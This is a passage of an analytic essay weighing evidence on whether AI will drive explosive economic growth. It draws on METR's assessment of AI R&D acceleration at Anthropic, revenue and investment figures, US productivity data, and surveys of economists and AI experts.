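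METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds evidence from inside an AI company, based on internal data and interviews with staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. METR also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

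In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who also wrote the 2021 report on explosive growth, greatly shortened his estimate of how long it will take to automate AI research, but became only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. The doubling counts against the view that more research labor is nearly useless without more computers, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

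All of this evidence changed Davidson's mind without any new information about economic history. Evidence of this kind can distinguish an acceleration from a fade, but so far it mostly covers one industry, whose researchers are unusually good at using AI.

### Revenue, investment and productivity

AI companies' revenue has grown very fast. A commenter on Schubert's post pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had tripled in a single quarter of 2026, a pace that would multiply it about 80-fold in a year. The commenter expected growth to slow soon but stay above 100% a year.

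Extending that rate to the end of the year would have put the company's revenue at about $800 billion a year, a projection that even the commenter thought would be foolish. The growth rate of fast-growing software companies usually falls by a third to a half each time their revenue doubles, according to an analysis quoted in the same comment. But by early May, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly close to $45 billion a year. If it only doubled every year, it would equal a tenth of today's US economy in about six years.

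Schubert argues that hype explains high valuations better than it explains high sales, because regular users can judge whether a product helps them. But some customers may be spending investors' money, and a product can be worth paying for even if it can't do research by itself.

Investment is another indication of what companies expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, find that five large technology firms spent about $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend about $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 2.4% of US output, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s. Assuming that firms invest only as much as they expect profits to support, Wachter and Wachter calculate that the AI sector's productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify this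 spending. After allowing for possible further jumps, they estimate that AI will add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total US growth by 2030.

Even the low end is several times larger than Acemoglu's estimate for a whole decade. But the calculation reflects what executives believe, and they could be wrong. Telecommunications executives also invested heavily in the late 1990s, shortly before many of their companies failed.

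There is much less sign of AI in the productivity figures. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that US output per hour grew 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4% a year since 2022. Some economists, including Brynjolfsson, credit AI with part of the improvement. But output has grown at about its old pace while hours worked have grown more slowly. In the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to about 5%.

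Output per hour can also rise because firms work their existing staff and machines harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of total factor productivity that removes this effect. That measure grew 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew about 2.5%.

CSIS also tried six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude. None of them predicted which industries' productivity growth had sped up by 2024. The industries that cut hours most after 2022 were those that had kept too many workers during the pandemic.

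These figures are strong evidence that AI had not transformed the US economy by early 2026. They are much weaker evidence about 2040, because a forecaster who expects an acceleration in the 2030s would also have expected little effect in the data by now. The industry figures end in 2024, before most of the progress described above. $45 billion a year is only about 0.14% of US output, so Anthropic's products could be very valuable to customers and still hardly affect the national total.

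### Whether the disagreement is about AI or the economy

If economists expect little growth only because they expect little progress in AI, direct evidence about AI should change their minds. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) compared published forecasts and concluded that low expectations for AI mostly explain economists' low growth forecasts. Economists and AI insiders differed mainly over how capable AI would become, rather than over how quickly firms would adopt it or how easily it could replace human work. His table includes a Goldman Sachs forecast in which AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, and a forecast by three economists in which it adds 2.8.

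The survey by Karger and colleagues points the other way. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public to predict US growth. Each respondent gave one forecast based on their own expectations about AI, and then one for each of three levels of AI progress.

In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory. It must do all this as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecasts for annual growth in total US output were:

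| Group | Own expectations about AI, 2045–2049 | Rapid AI progress, 2045–2049 | 80% range with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Accurate forecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Even if AI could do almost everything by 2030, the median economist would expect growth fifteen years later to be slower than the 4.1% a year the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. The AI experts would expect faster growth, but nothing close to explosive.

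Karger and colleagues report that the economists gave historical reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and power plants and data centers take years to build. Several economists also doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

Karger and colleagues found that 0.3% of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 came from disagreement about how likely each scenario was, and 16.1% came from disagreement about growth within a given scenario. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

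A rough calculation helps explain the difference. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% with slow progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Moving 13 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress therefore raises expected growth by less than 0.2 points. But under the rapid scenario, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

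Disagreement about AI matters little here because these economists don't expect AI to change growth very much. For someone who thinks the same AI would cause growth of 30% a year, raising the probability of that AI by 13 percentage points would raise expected growth by more than 3 percentage points. So Cunningham could be right about what separates well-known economists from AI company leaders, while Karger and colleagues are right about what separates economists from each other.

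Only about 3% of the experts invited to take the survey completed it. Respondents may also have interpreted the same scenario differently. If some expected robots to lag behind, for example, then some of the disagreement about the economy was really about AI. Schubert doubts that people fully absorbed the rapid scenario before answering, and he thinks few economists have studied the question closely enough to count as experts on it, so he gives their forecasts less weight than the trends. But those trends measure AI's abilities and sales, and they can't replace a forecast of how the whole economy would respond.

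### Where the growth record still counts

Someone who can observe AI speeding up research has much less need for data on economic growth since 5000 BC to judge whether AI could one day do research by itself. The direct evidence is mixed, since METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but it is far more relevant to this question than historical growth rates. A skeptic who still puts the chance of very capable AI this century at 1% has to explain that evidence, whatever probability she started with.

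The economy's response is a separate matter. Suppose two people both raise their estimate of the chance of AI that can do nearly all research from 20% to 90%. One thinks such AI would have a 10% chance of causing explosive growth, and the other gives it 60%, as Davidson did in 2021 for AI that could match top remote workers:

- at 10%, the chance of explosive growth rises from 2% to 9%
- at 60%, it rises from 12% to 54%.

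After seeing the new evidence, both people think explosive growth is four and a half times as likely as they did before, but one's estimate is still six times the other's. They now agree completely about AI, so learning more about its abilities alone won't close the gap.

Someone defending the 10% starting probability can point to weak links and to the steady growth that followed electricity and computers, while someone defending the 60% can point to the older feedback loop between people and ideas. The two arguments rely on different parts of the growth record, and the argument for 60% also relies on economic theory because the premodern data are so poor.

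Karger and colleagues suspect that their respondents may have relied too much on the historical data that the survey displayed prominently. The growth chart in their paper begins around 1980. A future survey could show half its economists that chart and the other half Karnofsky's, then ask both groups how fast the economy would grow if AI could do almost everything.
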